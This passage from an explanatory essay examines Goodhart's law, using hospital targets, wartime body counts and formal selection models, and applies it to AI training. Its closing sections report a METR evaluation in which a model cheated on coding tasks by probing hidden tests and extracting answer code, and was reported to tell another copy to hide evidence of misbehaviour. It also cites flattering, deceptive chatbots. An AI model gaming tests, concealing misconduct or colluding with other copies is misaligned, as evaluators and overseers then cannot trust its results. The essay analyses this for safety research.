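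Demanding more from a hospital does not always put more pressure on it. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study of a later 18-week target. The study found signs that hospitals chose patients according to the target instead of clinical need. This pattern disappeared only during the pandemic, when most hospitals had almost no chance of meeting the target. The researchers suggest that hospitals far from the target do not bother to try, although they did not study the hospitals' motives.

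The waiting-time figures became less accurate once they were a target, as Strathern's sentence implies, but patients were probably better off. "Breaking a proxy" can therefore mean that the number becomes less informative or that the goal suffers, and warnings about AI depend on the second meaning.

### Ordinary errors and extreme errors

Mathematicians have worked out when each of these happens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

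*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Here *ξ* is the error in *M* as a measure of the goal *G*. Optimization means keeping only the options with the highest *M*, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. The effect on *G* depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. Each applicant's exam score is their ability plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5.

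| Applicants admitted | Average score | Average ability | Correlation of score and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | 120 | 116 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 130 | 124 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 138 | 130 | 0.46 |

The exam ranks ability much less accurately among the best-scoring applicants, but each rise in the pass mark still selects abler students. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign" and show that, for very high thresholds, the average goal value of the selected options grows in a fixed proportion to the threshold. In this example the proportion is 0.8, so once the pass mark is very high, raising it by 10 points adds about 8 points of average ability. A link between the error and the goal changes the proportion but does not reverse the result, as long as both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error.

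The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose there are a million good applicants, each worth 100 points, and a million poor ones, each worth 0. Each applicant's score is their worth plus a random error of at least 10 points, and an error twice as large is eight times as rare.

| Minimum score | Good applicants who pass | Poor applicants who pass | Share who are good |
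|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 110 | 1,000,000 | 751 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 125 | 89% |
| 400 | 37 | 16 | 70% |

A moderate standard works almost perfectly, and a stricter one does worse, because anyone who scores 400 got there mostly by luck, and a good applicant needs only somewhat less luck than a poor one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. As a rule of thumb for such goals and errors, they suggest that even a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal is unsafe for picking anything narrower than the top 14%. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure instead becomes more reliable at the top.

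In the table, the strictest possible standard brings the share of good applicants back towards 50%, so over-optimization loses the benefit of selection but does no worse than a lottery. Selection can do worse than a lottery only if the error depends on the goal. For example, if only poor applicants can have a bonus above 20 points, perhaps because only they cheat, everyone who scores more than 120 is a poor applicant.

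El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal gets worse without limit as the measure rises, even though the error averages zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct another in which large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. With one choice of constants, the goal averages 1 among all options, about 0.14 among those with a measure above 10, and about 0.0001 among those with a measure above 100.

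A stronger optimizer therefore does worse under some kinds of error and better under others, and nobody knows which kind is typical of the scores that AI developers use. One reason for pessimism, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, is that a video recommendation program also changes what its users want, and this feedback can produce heavy tails. In their simulation, a measure that underestimated the addictiveness of recommendations had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidate programs, the one that scored highest on this measure reached a satisfaction of 986, while the highest satisfaction reached by any candidate was 56,539. They do not regard this simplified model as compelling evidence about real systems.

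### What a proxy leaves out

The other main formal approach treats a proxy as an incomplete list of what people value. It comes from a 2020 paper by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that when resources are limited, maximizing a proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth used their model for his invented society of happiness and beauty. If any beauty remained, a planner maximizing only happiness could give some up and use the resources to make people happier.

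Whether this is harmful depends on how much the omitted things matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it says that anyone who keeps giving up one good thing to get more of another will eventually exhaust the budget or fall below a given level of value. They showed that under this condition, maximizing any proxy that omits features can push true value below any level, provided some omitted feature can fall low enough.

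Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. The society that started with 2 of each good satisfies Compactness, yet maximizing happiness left it slightly better off, since beauty could not fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes any situation with a limit to how bad things can get. When Neth converts the total of happiness and beauty to a scale between 0 and 1, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, so maximizing happiness is as poor a choice as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

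He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that something the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every achievable world where that thing is at its minimum is worse than today's. The society that starts with 3 of each good meets the condition, because its total is 6 and no world without beauty exceeds 4.25, but the society that starts with 2 of each fails it, because its total is only 4. If the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

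Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have already shown that the omitted things end up at their minimum, so assuming that this minimum would be worse than the present leaves little to prove. But developers can still use the condition to look for something valuable that the score leaves out and that nobody would want to lose entirely. The result also concerns only the long run. English hospitals never took optimization that far, partly because they earned nothing extra for discharging a patient after two hours instead of just under four. A training process with no such ceiling keeps favouring higher scores until developers stop it. Neth considers stopping as soon as things get worse, which would require somebody to notice the decline.

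### Officers and training processes

An officer who invented a body count to protect his career knew that the number was false, and his superiors, who also wanted high numbers, had little reason to check it. Bevan and Hood describe the same collusion in Soviet industry, where the agencies that supervised factories depended on the same indicators as the factories. They also suggest that gaming spreads because honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

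All of this depends on people who have careers and something to fear. AI training favors whichever of a program's outputs score well, and a false answer with a high score has the same effect as a true one. Longer tours of duty or protection for honest officers might have made the body count more accurate, but AI training has no equivalent of these reforms.

The strongest historical cases are poor evidence that optimization by itself broke the proxies, because in nearly all of them somebody had a private reason to raise the number. Mathematics supports that claim better, as do cases like Paxson's bombers, where a search through many options led to a bad answer without any dishonesty.

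The difference between people and programs does not make AI safe. People also did not always pursue their targets as far as they could. General Weyand ignored the body count, and Soviet managers who falsified reports seldom claimed much more than 100% of the plan. Neth expects more trouble from AI because training applies so much optimization pressure and because one system may affect the whole world. But a developer can change the score and train the program again, while Westmoreland could not repeat a year of the war with a different measure.

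### Cheating on METR's tests

Recent AI systems provide evidence that does not rely on an analogy. Neth cites 2025 research by Williams and colleagues as evidence that chatbots trained on users' approval become flattering and deceptive because users like it. He also cites research by Chen and colleagues from the same year on models that exploit flaws in the scoring of coding problems and hide it.

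A test from June 2026 shows how far such behaviour can distort a measurement. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

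The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
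| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. None of these rates is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. Discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

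METR considers none of its three estimates robust. Transformer notes that, by METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so they were not an independent check.

The case does well on the first two checks. METR reported its own test, and says that OpenAI's review of the post before publication did not change its conclusions. It had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same tools, so the score was probably a better guide to those models' ability. The evidence on optimization pressure is incomplete. Training rewards high scores, but METR did not trace this model's cheating to its training, and it believes that prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models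 cheat.

Some of the model's behaviour resembled the officers' more than the simple picture of training would suggest. OpenAI told METR about incidents including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents, and said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved less visibly, because that model might have learned to evade detection. For the same reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a clean record may only show that the model has stopped writing it down.

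Bevan and Hood make a similar point about Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on historical death records would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if Shipman had known about such a check and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

### Whether the stories are still needed

AI cases like METR's have clear advantages over the Cold War stories. They concern the systems people are worried about, so nobody has to infer how programs will behave from how officers did. Researchers can also train the same model with and without a flawed score and compare the results, a direct test of cause that historians can't run on events in the Mekong Delta.

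But the METR result takes several paragraphs to explain, while a newcomer needs only one sentence to understand an officer who says 250 to get his headquarters off the radio. An illustration has to be true and show the mechanism the writer means, but it doesn't have to show how common the failure is. The body count in the field and the Washington thefts meet this standard for false reporting, as the Tambov factory does for distorted action. The nail factory and the tank network do not meet it. An entrance exam or Neth's arithmetic illustrates a failure without dishonesty better than any of the war stories.

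The historical cases are also evidence of how the people who commission and receive the numbers behave, which the AI tests do not measure. MACV's generals blocked estimates they did not like, and nobody systematically audited the English hospital figures. People at AI companies have careers to consider too, and a test result can affect whether their company may release a product. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use its review to block such conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
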